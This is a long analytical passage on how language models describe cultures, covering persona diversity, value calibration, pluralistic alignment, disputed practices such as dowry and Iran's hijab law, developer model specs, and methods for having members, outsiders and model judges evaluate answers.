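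The extra agreement on corruption is thus a reason for caution about replacing a survey with ten chatbots, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can report that Peruvians disagree. A more direct test would be to ask each model how many of 100 adults in Peru would choose each option, and compare its estimates with the survey.

### Invented people compared with real ones

Evidence about groups within one country is thinner. One example is the Indian stories that Seth and colleagues collected, which had an excess of Hindu families in all four states. Another is *A Tale of Two Identities*, in which Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, such as what their average day was like. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions while playing invented people. Some prompts gave only the person's race, while the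 fullest also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status.

To measure variety, the team averaged the distances in meaning between all the texts from one group. These are the scores when the models knew only the person's race:

| Group | Real people | Models | Models as a share of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.917 | 1.684 | 88% |
| African American or Black | 1.878 | 1.388 | 74% |
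| Hispanic or Latino | 1.974 | 1.190 | 60% |
| Asian | 1.857 | 1.110 | 60% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.905 | 1.101 | 58% |

Real people were about equally varied in every group. The models' white characters came fairly close to that variety, but their minority characters were far more alike.

The scores are odd because the published formula can't give an average distance much above 1 for groups of this size. The team may have doubled the average, as it did with two other measures. Doubling wouldn't change the percentages.

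We would expect some uniformity when a prompt gives only a race, since it leaves out details such as whether an Asian participant is a nurse or a student. But the prompts for white characters gave just as little detail, so this doesn't explain why the minority characters were more alike. Adding the full profile raised the models' overall score from 1.621 to 1.713, about a third of the way to the people's 1.910. The study doesn't report this improvement by race, and newer models have replaced all three it tested.

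### Adding the missing spread

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* used newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and tried to restore the variety. When the researchers told models to answer as a typical person from a country, the models' answers varied much less than those of real respondents. This is partly a result of the instruction, since repeated descriptions of the average Ghanaian, for example, should be similar.

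The researchers then gave the models value personas, which are short written descriptions, each based on a real respondent's answers to the survey questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, such as those on religion and authority. A model read the description and answered other survey questions as that person would. The researchers averaged the answers over many respondents to get an estimate for the country. In tests on ten countries, this reduced the error for most combinations of model and country, and it helped most where the models had done worst, as in Ghana. The answers became more varied but still varied much less than real people's.

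The usual way to spread a model's answers is to raise the temperature, T, which makes unlikely options more probable. On a rating scale this also tends to pull the average towards the middle. The study therefore adds a correction. If p is the model's probability for an option and r is the option's number on the scale, then:

new probability ∝ p^(1/T) × e^(βr)

T sets the spread, and the software chooses β so that the average stays where it was. Here is an invented example with four options, from 1 ("not at all acceptable") to 4 ("fully acceptable"), and T = 2:

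| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 4% | 16% | 76% | 4% | 2.80 |
| Higher temperature only | 12% | 24% | 52% | 12% | 2.64 |
| With the correction | 8% | 20% | 56% | 16% | 2.80 |

For each question, the researchers chose T using real responses to the other questions. The spread of the corrected answers was much closer to that of real people's answers.

The method leaves the answers unchanged if each option is, for example, twice as likely as the one before it, because the correction then exactly cancels the effect of the temperature. More importantly, it adds disagreement without showing who disagrees or why. It could improve an estimate that three in ten guests would mind a late arrival, but the Norwegian wouldn't learn from it that those three are likely to be the bride's older relatives.

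### From simulated people to one explanation

In all of these experiments, models answered on behalf of people, one reply at a time, rather than explaining a culture. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review that reports no experiment, distinguishes variety across repeated answers, each giving a different view, from variety within a single answer that covers several views. Dhingra says that current models tend to favour the second. If so, studies of simulated respondents may overstate how much variety is lost when a model explains a culture.

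The Norwegian will probably ask only once, so each answer has to show the variety. Suppose a grader collects 20 answers from each of two models. Each answer from the first model names the same four kinds of wedding. The second model's answers cover eight kinds in total, but each names only one. A measure of how much the 20 answers differ would favour the second model, although the first serves the Norwegian better. The grader should count the kinds named in each answer as well as in the whole set.

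The count should include only variants that the answer describes. A guest can't use the statement "India is a diverse country and customs vary by region", even though it is true. From "In Tamil Nadu the main moment is usually the tying of a pendant", the guest learns what varies and where. The members' reference answers show which variants to look for. Where members largely agree, one general sentence is enough.

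A grader can also measure what readers conclude by using the task Cimpian and colleagues gave their participants. Two groups of Norwegians, one that has read the answer and one that hasn't, estimate how many of 100 Hindu weddings in Delhi have a groom who arrives on horseback. The grader compares both estimates with a count from local photographers. If the photographers count 50, the non-readers guess 60 and the readers guess 95, the answer has made the weddings seem more alike than readers would otherwise have assumed. This can happen even if every sentence in the answer is defensible. The grader can then replace "grooms arrive on horseback" with "about half the grooms arrive on horseback" and repeat the test with new readers.

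## Explaining practices and values that members dispute

The Norwegian guest may also have heard of dowry, the money or goods that many Indian brides' families give to the groom's. India banned it in 1961, but the practice continues, and police record thousands of deaths a year connected with dowry demands. An answer that treats dowry as one more custom that varies, like arriving by horse or by car, would leave out that many Indians think it is wrong.

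### Reporting, explaining and judging

An answer about a disputed practice can report what members do and value, explain their reasons, or judge the practice. "Many families still pay a dowry, although it's illegal" is a report. "Some parents see it as their daughter's share of the family's wealth" explains a reason, and "Dowry is wrong" is a judgment.

In a short answer, a model can easily confuse explaining a practice with judging it. "Dowry is a way of honouring the bride" seems to explain the practice, but it leaves out who sees it that way, so the model appears to approve. Adding "some parents say" fixes this. "Dowry persists because of backward attitudes" has the opposite fault. It is a judgment worded as an explanation, and no parent would give that reason.

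The reasons people give for what they do may differ from the causes. A father may say he gives a dowry out of love, and also know that the groom's family would call off the wedding if he didn't. A model's answer should mention both motives if there is evidence for both.

A language model can report that members of a culture condemn a practice without condemning it itself. If a Norwegian asks about dowry, the model can mention that Indian women's groups have campaigned against it for decades and that courts imprison people for dowry deaths. The Norwegian then learns how serious the objections are, whether or not the model gives its own verdict. Giving the number of deaths is also reporting, and omitting it to seem respectful would mislead the reader.

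### Value pluralism and relativism

Whether a model should ever give a verdict depends partly on what moral disagreement is. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued for value pluralism, the view that there are several real values, such as liberty, equality and mercy, which can conflict and cannot all be ranked on one scale. A daughter's freedom to choose her husband and the closeness of a family that decides together may both be worth having, though no household can fully have both.

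Berlin distinguished pluralism from relativism, which judges a practice only by its own culture's standards. He compared relativism to one person preferring coffee and another champagne, with nothing more to discuss. He thought values differ from tastes because people can understand why another society pursued an end they would not choose themselves. He also believed nearly all societies share some values.

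The standard objection to relativism is that it makes reformers wrong by definition. If most families in a town accept dowry and the town's standards determine what is right, a woman who campaigns against dowry is wrong until enough of her neighbours agree with her. Relativism also depends on the assumption Narayan criticized, that each culture has a single set of standards.

The philosopher Leo Strauss argued against Berlin that pluralism turns into relativism, because without a common scale nobody can show that one choice between values is better than another. Pluralists reply that people can give good reasons in a particular case without a general ranking. For example, a family that threatens a bride to get a larger dowry sacrifices her safety for nothing that she or her parents value. This reply is less helpful when both families want the gift and the objection is that each such gift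 makes it harder for poorer parents to refuse to give one.

Pluralism is the better guide for explaining disputed practices and values because it gives writers a reason to show what each side hopes to protect but doesn't require them to treat every position as equally good.

### Three forms of pluralism for models

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) proposes three ways for a model to reflect different values. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers, either as a set or combined in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions a society accepts in public debate. A steerable model answers faithfully from a specified viewpoint. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a target population would.

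The Overton form suits the outsider best because one reply can contain several views, but it requires deciding which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They don't specify which population or how large a part. Most Norwegians would call dowry unreasonable, but a Norwegian who asks why families pay it needs to hear the views of people who disagree with that judgment.

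Part of this difficulty disappears when the question is about what members think. An answer can report a view because many members hold it, or because its few supporters control the law, without endorsing it as reasonable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, asks researchers to state whether their reference is the judgments of people in general, of a country or region, or of a smaller group. It suggests further research on Overton pluralism tied to a particular group. The Norwegian's question calls for this kind of answer, one that gives the range of views among Indians.

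Steering a model toward a particular perspective suits a follow-up question, such as "How would a mother who paid a dowry defend it?", but works badly as a default. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists two common uses of steering: adapting models to particular cultures and personalizing them to a user's values. Personalization would give a Norwegian feminist and a Norwegian conservative different accounts of the same Indian families, and each would probably find their own account convincing.

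Matching the spread of opinion across answers also fails, because a reader may see only one side. Suppose 70 percent of a country opposes a law, 20 percent supports it and 10 percent has no opinion. A model that matched these proportions would tell one reader in five only why the law is good. Including the percentages in every answer would show each reader how opinion is divided.

Percentages can still mislead if a reader or a model thinks they settle who is right. If most people in a country want to deny a religious minority the right to marry by its own rites, a model whose answers match the population's views will usually argue against the minority. If the model instead reported the percentage, the reader would learn what the minority faces. Population figures also count people whom a practice doesn't affect, since a poll on a rule for women, for example, usually includes men.

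### How well models do each

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan and colleagues, 2025) tested coverage by asking about 1,200 Americans for their views on 60 contested questions and how well answers from eight models represented those views. The researchers grouped participants with similar views and calculated:

coverage = groups that felt represented / all groups

The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, so on a typical question, people holding most of the views didn't feel represented by the answer. The measure is demanding, since a person may give an accurate summary a low rating for being short or for coming right before the opposing view. It also counts small groups as much as large ones, which makes it useful for detecting neglected minorities but much less useful for judging proportion.

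Training may help models explain disputed practices and values. Modular Pluralism, an earlier system, combines a general model with several smaller ones, each trained on text from a particular community, and then merges their comments into one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single small model to produce the range of views directly. This model beat both Modular Pluralism and ordinary prompting on coverage and accuracy. But a benchmark contains only the views its makers collected, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns. A model could learn to cover every American view of arranged marriage and still omit the views that matter most in Lucknow.

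The evidence on steering is less encouraging. Khan and colleagues found that the models they tested imitated people from particular countries poorly. Value personas only partly solve that problem. Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training made models worse at arguing the other side.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2025) found that models described how a group's opinions were distributed more accurately than they reproduced that distribution when answering as its members. This is useful for explaining disputed practices, which requires describing how opinion is distributed. But models may still invent percentages or repeat ones that are ten years old, so the numbers they give from memory aren't safe to quote.

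### What preference data show about disagreement

Developers who want models to reflect several outlooks need to know what people in different places prefer. PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, links 1,500 people born in 75 countries to 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants described themselves and their values, then talked to several models at once, often about a subject they expected people to disagree on, and rated the replies. How the models ranked depended on who was in the sample, so a developer who collected ratings only in the United States might have chosen a different model from one who collected them more widely.

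PRISM gives stronger evidence that people disagree than of how views differ between countries. It averages 20 people per country of birth, and many countries have far fewer, so a difference between, say, the participants from India and those from Kenya could easily come from a handful of people. All the conversations were also in English.

*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), by researchers led by a team at Meta, describes a larger successor, the Community Alignment dataset. The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, Brazil, France, Italy and India. The answers people preferred varied significantly more than the answers 21 leading models gave.

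That finding shows a flaw in how developers usually collect preferences. If all the candidate answers about dowry are similarly cautious, a rater who wants a firm condemnation and a rater who wants a sympathetic account of the parents can only choose among cautious answers, so the data doesn't capture their disagreement. The researchers therefore deliberately generated candidates that differed, then collected almost 200,000 comparisons from people in the five countries.

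Both datasets record which answers people like, not what they think about a practice. An Indian who opposes dowry may still prefer an answer that explains it calmly. A national average of these ratings also does not show whether the people described in an answer would accept that answer, since the raters from India may have no experience of their community. Opinion surveys are a more direct source for what members believe, although they are hard to conduct in some countries.

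### An example: why women in Iran wear the hijab

Suppose a Norwegian reading about Iran asks a model why women there wear the hijab. The answer depends on both what the law requires and what women believe. Iranian law has required women to cover their hair in public since the early 1980s, so an observer can't tell whether a woman wearing a headscarf in the street would choose to wear it.

Kaviani reports in *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* that the patrols have largely vanished and uncovered hair is now common, but that the law remains and the change is uneven. In September, AP's *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026) described women sitting bareheaded at cafes in Tehran while hard-liners pressed for a clampdown. The new head of the Basij, a state militia, told commanders to deal with the issue without harming internal cohesion. In 2022, Mahsa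 Amini died after the morality police arrested her, and the state killed more than 500 people in suppressing the protests that followed. An answer based on text from that year would now be wrong about daily life in Tehran, but it would also be wrong to say that the law makes the hijab optional.

Iranians dispute both the rule requiring hijab and the belief behind it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian judiciary cracks down on hijab compliance*, the judiciary chief said that "nudity" in the streets distressed religious people. Karimi and Lister (2026), in *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab*, call the dispute a cultural fault line. A model can take figures on Iranians' views from several surveys.

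GAMAAN (2023), a research foundation registered in the Netherlands, asked about both belief and Iran's compulsory hijab law in an online survey in June 2020. Frantzman's *Iran media reveals 70% may oppose compulsory hijab laws* relays figures from Fars, a pro-government Iranian news agency. Statista reports a survey of more than 1,200 adults by Stasis Consulting, an American firm. DW, the German broadcaster, reports a study from the Iranian president's office.

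| Survey | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| President's office, 2006 and 2014 | Whether the government should dictate what women wear | 34%, later 49%, said it should not |
| GAMAAN, 2020 | The legal obligation | About 72% opposed it, 15% insisted on it |
| GAMAAN, 2020 | Belief in the hijab | 58% did not believe in it |
| Fars | The legal obligation | 70% opposed it |
| Fars | Belief in the hijab, among women | 85% believed in it |
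| Stasis, about 2024 | How the morality police treat women who don't comply | 55% disagreed with it, 37% agreed |

GAMAAN and Fars have opposite political reasons to skew their results, so their close agreement on the law is fairly strong evidence that most Iranians oppose compulsion. Their figures on belief differ widely, so an answer should not quote either one alone.

Both pairs of figures imply that some people accept the hijab but reject the law. In GAMAAN's survey, opponents of the law outnumbered those who didn't believe in the hijab by 14 percentage points, so at least 14 percent of respondents opposed the law without rejecting the hijab. If the Fars figures both held for women, at least 55 percent of women would believe in the hijab and oppose the law, because 70 and 85 percent together exceed 100 percent by 55 points.

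The sampling problems are serious. GAMAAN's respondents volunteer online, which protects their anonymity but lets people with strong views take part more often. Its researchers wrote in The Conversation that the state had blocked a survey application, that bots had targeted at least one survey and that supporters of the government were hard to reach. Suppose opponents of the law were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. If p is the real share of opponents, then:

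observed share = 2p / (2p + 1 − p)

An observed 72 percent would then correspond to a real share of about 56 percent. GAMAAN weights its respondents to resemble the population, but this reduces the distortion only to the extent that the characteristics it uses are related to people's views.

A large survey can still be unrepresentative. GAMAAN's *Iranians Political Preferences in 2024* (2025) had 77,216 respondents inside Iran, and after weighting, their answers carried as much information as those of 20,492 equally weighted people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error below one percentage point, but that margin doesn't apply to volunteers. The results also represent only literate adults. Many of those excluded are probably older women in villages, who may be more attached to the hijab.

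Stasis's result is a reason not to assume that hardly anyone supports enforcement. Its 37 percent is more than twice GAMAAN's 15 percent, but the questions differ, and a person might accept the way police treat offenders without insisting on the rule. Differences between men and women were small in GAMAAN's polls. National Secular Society's *Poll* (2022) reports that 74 percent of women and 71 percent of men were against compulsion, so men's answers don't account for the majority.

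Here is an invented one-sided reply:

> Iranian women wear the hijab as an expression of modesty and faith, values at the heart of their culture.

This is respectful, and many women in Iran would give those reasons. But it never mentions the law, and it makes a woman who goes out bareheaded sound less Iranian. "Iranian women wear the hijab because the regime forces them to" is just as one-sided, since it portrays every woman who covers her hair as a victim.

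An evasive reply avoids both faults:

Women's reasons for wearing the hijab vary widely, and people inside and outside Iran hold many views on it.

No sentence in it is false, and a grader looking for essentializing would find nothing to mark. A reader could nevertheless finish it without knowing that there is a law. This answer does better:

> Some Iranian women want to wear the hijab, but the law has required all women to cover their hair in public since the early 1980s. By autumn 2026 patrols were rare and many women in Tehran went out bareheaded, but the law was still in force and hard-liners wanted it enforced again. Women who choose the hijab often describe it as a religious duty or a matter of modesty. Others wear it for a job, for their parents or to avoid trouble. Some religious women cover their hair and oppose the law, while others think the state is right to require it. Women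 have gone to prison for refusing, and the state killed hundreds of people when it put down the protests of 2022. About 70 percent of Iranians oppose the legal requirement, according to both an exile-run online survey from 2020 and figures from a pro-government news agency. Neither source is very reliable, and their figures differ on how many women believe in the hijab itself. Enforcement may have changed since autumn, so it's worth checking recent news if you are planning a trip.

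The reply shows women on different sides without suggesting that the sides are equal in number or power. It doesn't say that compulsion is wrong. Some readers will think it should, and developers' rules offer only partial guidance on this.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October, OpenAI reorganized it around five values, including honesty and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), approaching questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it thinks they want to hear that view. A Norwegian who sounds hostile to Islam should therefore get the same account of Iran as one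 who sounds sympathetic.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the updated spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), instructed the model to generally present laws, social norms and cultural perspectives on moral questions without taking a stance. However, the model was to say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. It was also to give proper context for less mainstream traditions and represent the groups that hold them with respect.

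The 2025 text illustrates this with a question about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value jirgas and adds that some rulings have drawn criticism for conflicting with national law or human rights standards. The rejected answer recommends replacing jirgas with modern courts. The example separates explanation from judgment well, but the approved answer doesn't say who the critics are. A reader could conclude that only outsiders object, although Afghan women have objected too.

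The same document calls it "lying by omission" to withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. It also says no topic is off limits merely because it is controversial. The evasive reply about the hijab would break both rules.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives similar guidance. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer its own opinion on the most divisive ones, but it should also avoid false balance. It should not lie or mislead through selective emphasis, and it should be wary of flattening the world's diversity. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports that the company has since discussed AI with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Such talks can bring in traditions that the company had overlooked, but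 a cleric doesn't necessarily speak for the women in his congregation.

Neither company's rules settle whether the answer about Iran should condemn compulsion. Under the 2025 Spec, a law that punishes women for uncovering their hair could count as a fundamental violation of human rights, which the model should call wrong, or as a moral question on which it should take no side. The Spec's examples don't include dress codes. The restraint in Anthropic's constitution applies mainly to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree, so applying it here also requires a definition of "reasonable".

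OpenAI has a general reason for leaving such cases open. It argues that if its models decided which instructions to follow based on the company's view of the social good, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This argument applies less strongly to a moral judgment stated in an explanation than to a model acting on its own moral views. Leaving the judgment out is also a moral choice, though one that readers on different sides can accept more easily.

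The 2025 Spec's rule on proportion is just as hard to apply. Under this rule, the model should give each view attention according to its acceptance and the evidence for it, but the rule doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Measuring acceptance among Iranians, Muslims worldwide or Norwegians would produce a different balance in each case. When an outsider asks about Iran, Iranians are the obvious choice, but the women who are subject to the law have a claim to more space than their share of the population.

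Models also don't always follow published rules. OpenAI measured compliance across the whole Spec at 72 percent for GPT-4o and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but these figures don't show how either model handles a disputed custom. A grader can write a narrower rule for each disputed practice before reading any answers. For the hijab, the answer must mention the law and its current enforcement, give reasons from women who wear it willingly and from women who refuse, and date any statistic. It may call compulsion wrong if it presents this as a judgment and doesn't extend it to women who choose to cover their hair.

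## Having members and outsiders judge the answers

A grader can count the topics, marked words and kinds of wedding in an answer, and check what it says about a disputed practice. An answer could do well on all of these and still seem wrong to an Indian reader, or leave the Norwegian with false beliefs. To find out, the grader needs to have members of the culture judge the description, and to measure outsiders' beliefs before and after they read it.

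### What members notice and counts miss

*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) applies Geertz's distinction to testing models. A thin evaluation checks observable features, such as whether a picture of a landmark has the right shape. In a thick evaluation, evaluators ask members of a culture what the picture means to them.

The team worked with 15 people in India, 11 in Pakistan and 11 in Sri Lanka. Participants wrote prompts from their own experience, such as a request for a picture of Punjabi women outside a famous mosque in Lahore. They commented alone on the images a model produced, then discussed them in four-hour workshops.

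Participants judged the images in five ways. Incorrectness is a factual error, such as giving Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower the wrong shape. Standard scores handle this one best because there is a single right answer. Missingness is the absence of something expected, such as Sri Lanka's beaches and railway stations. Specificity is whether details fit the particular group, for example whether a *sari* is Marathi or northern. Coherence is whether the details belong together, and one participant objected to people boating at a *gurdwara*, a Sikh place of worship. Connotation is what the picture suggests. Many Pakistani men have beards, but a set of pictures in which they all do evoked a Western stereotype.

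Qadri and colleagues leave open how far this carries over to text. A picture has to show one particular *sari*, while a writer can add "some" or "in Tamil Nadu" and mention what the text leaves out. But the five categories seem usable for writing. *JuICE* (2026) adapted them to long answers about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in which 44 native speakers marked faults. One story used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Almost half of the faults people found needed this kind of interpretation.

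An automatic check of the answers' claims against Wikipedia missed most of the faults that people had marked. Its F1 score against their marks was only 0.20, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of real faults that a method finds with the share of its flags that are right.

Counting the faults that members mark isn't enough either, because a model can keep its count low by saying little about the culture. For *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), 108 people from 71 places in India marked faults in 540 stories set in places they knew. Llama 3.3 had the fewest, at 3.5 per story, compared with 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Llama's stories had about half as many culturally specific details, such as foods and rituals, and readers found them less relatable, at 3.3 out of 5 against 4.1.

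Across all the stories, the correlation between faults and relatability was only −0.27. Part of the reason may be that each story apparently had a single reader, since 108 people reading five stories each would account for all 540. Some readers are stricter than others, and this design can't separate a reader's strictness from a story's quality.

### Recruiting and questioning members

Researchers rely heavily on universities because participants are easiest to find there. The 24 people whose comments produced the list of faults in *TALES* came from one academic institution and were about 24 years old on average. They caught many faults, such as a wedding guest wearing a *mundavalya*, an ornament that only the bride and groom wear, but they are less likely to know what a wedding costs a village family. The larger study found more faults in stories set in small towns than in big cities, and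 a panel from Delhi and Mumbai would probably miss many of the faults in the small-town stories.

For the wedding question, the grader should recruit Indians from several regions and religions, including grandparents as well as recent couples. To cover different classes, the panel should include people who have served at large weddings as well as people who have paid for them. Indians living in Norway are useful because they know what a Norwegian will misunderstand, but their picture of Indian weddings may date from the year they left, so the grader should report their answers separately.

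*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence worth copying. Nineteen people from five African communities judged illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. After practising, they scored the stories alone. They then met to discuss the stories they agreed on, followed by those they didn't, and could keep or change their interpretations. Scoring alone first is especially important in a mixed group, where a young woman may not want to contradict a man of her father's age.

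Members should begin by marking anything that seems wrong or odd and explaining why in their own words. They can then answer four questions:

- Which statements are wrong, and are they true of anyone you know?
- Have you been to a wedding like this, and if so, where and when?
- What would a guest need to know that the answer leaves out?
- Would you want a stranger to read this before coming to a wedding in your family, and why?

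Members should be asked separately whether a sentence is true and whether they want it repeated, because they can think it is true and still not want it repeated. *StereoTales* similarly asked its raters two separate questions about each association: whether it reinforced a harmful stereotype and whether it was common in reality.

A panel of 20 is large enough to find faults but too small to show how common an opinion is. If 12 of the 20 approved of an answer, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way, even if the panel were a random sample.

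### Reporting disagreement

An average rating can hide two opposed camps, so the report should include how many people chose each rating, which groups they belong to, and their reasons.

Agreement scores can also mislead. The Xichangana speakers from Mozambique in Ochieng and colleagues' study scored 0.33 for agreement, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the Hausa group from Nigeria. Yet the Mozambicans shared a low opinion of the stories, rating them 24.5 out of 100 on average. Their agreement score was low because they gave nearly all the stories similar marks, which left little difference between stories to agree about.

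How to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant described egg-cracking contests at Nauroz, the new year festival, in the northern town of Skardu. Another had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. Both can be right, so an answer only has to name the place. If members disagree about whether the law requires a couple to register their marriage, the grader can look it up. But no fact will settle whether a picture of a city should include its electricity poles.

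Researchers often remove such disputes from their data. *JuICE* kept a fault only if every person who checked it agreed. This makes the remaining judgments more reliable but leaves out faults that only some members see. A grader should keep the disputed faults in a separate list.

### When members prefer a flattering picture

Participants in Pakistan disagreed about the electricity poles. "Do we want [the images] to wash away our sins?" one asked. Some wanted more women in Western clothes, to counter the idea that Pakistan is backward. Another replied that the images should show the culture and not a small minority. One participant expected officials and ambassadors to want the best images, but preferred to keep the stray cats.

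People who expect prejudice from outsiders have good reason to want a favourable account. The colleague's mother may well prefer an answer that doesn't mention guests talking through the ceremony. Members also repeat stereotypes about themselves, as the father does when he says that Indians care about family while Westerners care about themselves.

Asking people about particular events leaves less room for flattery than asking about customs in general. For example, the question could be "How did the groom arrive at the last three weddings you went to?" instead of "How do grooms arrive?" But a wedding with 800 guests has more people to report it than one with 50, so if grooms arrive on horseback more often at big weddings, the replies will overstate how common this is.

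Flattery can also do harm. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) had 570 people assess job applicants with photographs. Other raters had scored AI-generated faces at 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness and real ones at 2.99. People who had seen the generated faces then rated real candidates lower. Weddings are very different from job applications, but a guest who expects a palace may similarly judge a rented hall more harshly.

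### What the outsider believes afterwards

Members of a culture can't judge what an outsider will learn from an answer, because they already know what it leaves out. The most important test of an explanation written for outsiders is whether they understand the culture better after reading it.

The grader recruits Norwegians who have never been to an Indian wedding and randomly assigns them to read one of two answers or an unrelated text of the same length. Everyone answers the same questions before and after reading. The group that reads the unrelated text shows how much people's estimates change just from answering twice.

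About ten of the questions should have answers that the grader can check against surveys or counts from wedding halls. For example, how many of 100 Hindu weddings in Delhi have more than 300 guests? A few questions should concern things that neither answer mentions, to see whether readers draw false conclusions about them. Then, for each reader:

error = average of |estimate − measured value|

effect of an answer = fall in error with the answer − fall in error with the unrelated text

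The vertical bars mean that only the size of a mistake counts, so guesses that are too high don't cancel out guesses that are too low.

To measure how alike the weddings seem, the grader asks how many of the 100 grooms arrive on a horse, by car or in some other way. If p is the share a reader gives to each option, then:

perceived sameness = Σp²

This figure is roughly the chance that two of those grooms, picked at random, arrive in the same way. A reader who answers 60, 30 and 10 gets 0.46, and one who answers 90, 8 and 2 gets 0.82. The target is the figure calculated from the real counts, because an answer can also make weddings seem more varied than they are.

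Readers should also rate how confident they are. An answer does harm if it makes them more confident without making them more accurate. Asking them again a week later shows what they remember.

There are very few experiments of this kind. None appears to have measured what readers believe about another culture after reading a model's explanation of it and then checked those beliefs against survey data. Ochieng and colleagues say they didn't test effects on readers.

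The nearest test concerns American political parties. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 500 Democrats and Republicans to estimate how a typical member of the other party would answer six questions about buying environmentally friendly products. Each participant then talked for ten minutes with GPT-4o, which played a typical member of that party, and estimated again. The second estimates were 0.39 points closer to the other party's real answers on a five-point scale.

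They improved even though the chatbot was inaccurate. Real Republicans averaged 3.73 and the chatbot playing one scored 3.08, which made it too hostile to green products, but Democrats had imagined Republicans as even more hostile. Lira Luttges and colleagues conclude that a guide only has to be less wrong than the learner. This doesn't fully explain why Republicans also improved, since their average estimate of Democrats was already closer to the truth than their chatbot was. One possible reason is that individual guesses that were too high and too low had cancelled out in the average. The error formula above uses each reader's own mistakes to avoid this problem.

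This part of the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering twice. A later experiment with a control group found that most of the increase in warmth towards the other party faded within a week, but it didn't retest accuracy. Also, the chatbot was playing a member of a group, which is a different task from explaining the group.

Other experiments measured how participants felt about a group or how they categorised it. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026), 658 white Americans talked to GPT-4o about Latin American immigrants. When the model presented the immigrants as fellow Americans, or as both American and Latin American, participants saw them as less of a separate group than control participants did. The conversations had no significant direct effect on behaviour. A model's framing can therefore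 change how separate a group seems, at least when the model is told to persuade.

In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans*, Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025) surveyed 605 people in the United States and Latin America before and after they discussed disputed issues with a chatbot. Americans who enjoyed the conversation reported more empathy for other cultures. The study found no such link among Latin Americans, who more often found the chatbot ignorant of their culture. Greater empathy doesn't show that the chatbot portrayed a culture accurately, since an outsider can enjoy a conversation that a member would find ill-informed.

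### What model judges can label

Reading 900 answers takes people a long time, so graders will want a model to judge some of them. Model judges do well when the standard is written down. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two model judges decided whether answers agreed with a documented norm. On 20 answers, each matched the majority verdict of three people 90 percent of the time (Cohen's kappa = 0.80).

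Model judges are worse at noticing missing context than at finding language mistakes. In *JuICE*, the six strongest judges found between 36 and 72 percent of language mistakes, but only 19 to 31 percent of the places where essential context was missing. A model that leaves the dinner hour out of its own answers is unlikely to notice when another model does the same. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.51. Earlier Gemini and GPT models had helped to find the faults in the dataset, which probably favours their successors. No judge caught more than 48 percent of the faults that people had found.

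Judges can also share their mistakes. *StereoTales* had its 23 models rate the associations they produced in stories, and every model produced some that it rated as harmful. The models agreed with the British raters 77 percent of the time and with one another about 80 percent of the time. Compared with those raters, they understated the harm of associations about income, education and religion, and overstated the harm of those about gender. Approval from five judges that share mistakes is much weaker evidence than approval from five independent judges.

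A judge that works for one community may fail for another. All five judges that Ochieng and colleagues tested correlated strongly with the Luo members' scores (0.82 to 0.89), but the same judges scored the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points too high. In *DIWALI* (2025), two small judges also overrated the cultural relevance of texts adapted for India.

*CURE* (2025) reports better results. Its judge's ratings of 400 answers correlated with those of trained annotators at 0.72 to 0.81, and they agreed most closely on connotation. The task was easier, since the judge rated whole answers and didn't have to locate each fault. Even so, 38 percent of the largest disagreements involved distinctions between subgroups, and in 24 percent the judge had mistaken length for consistency.

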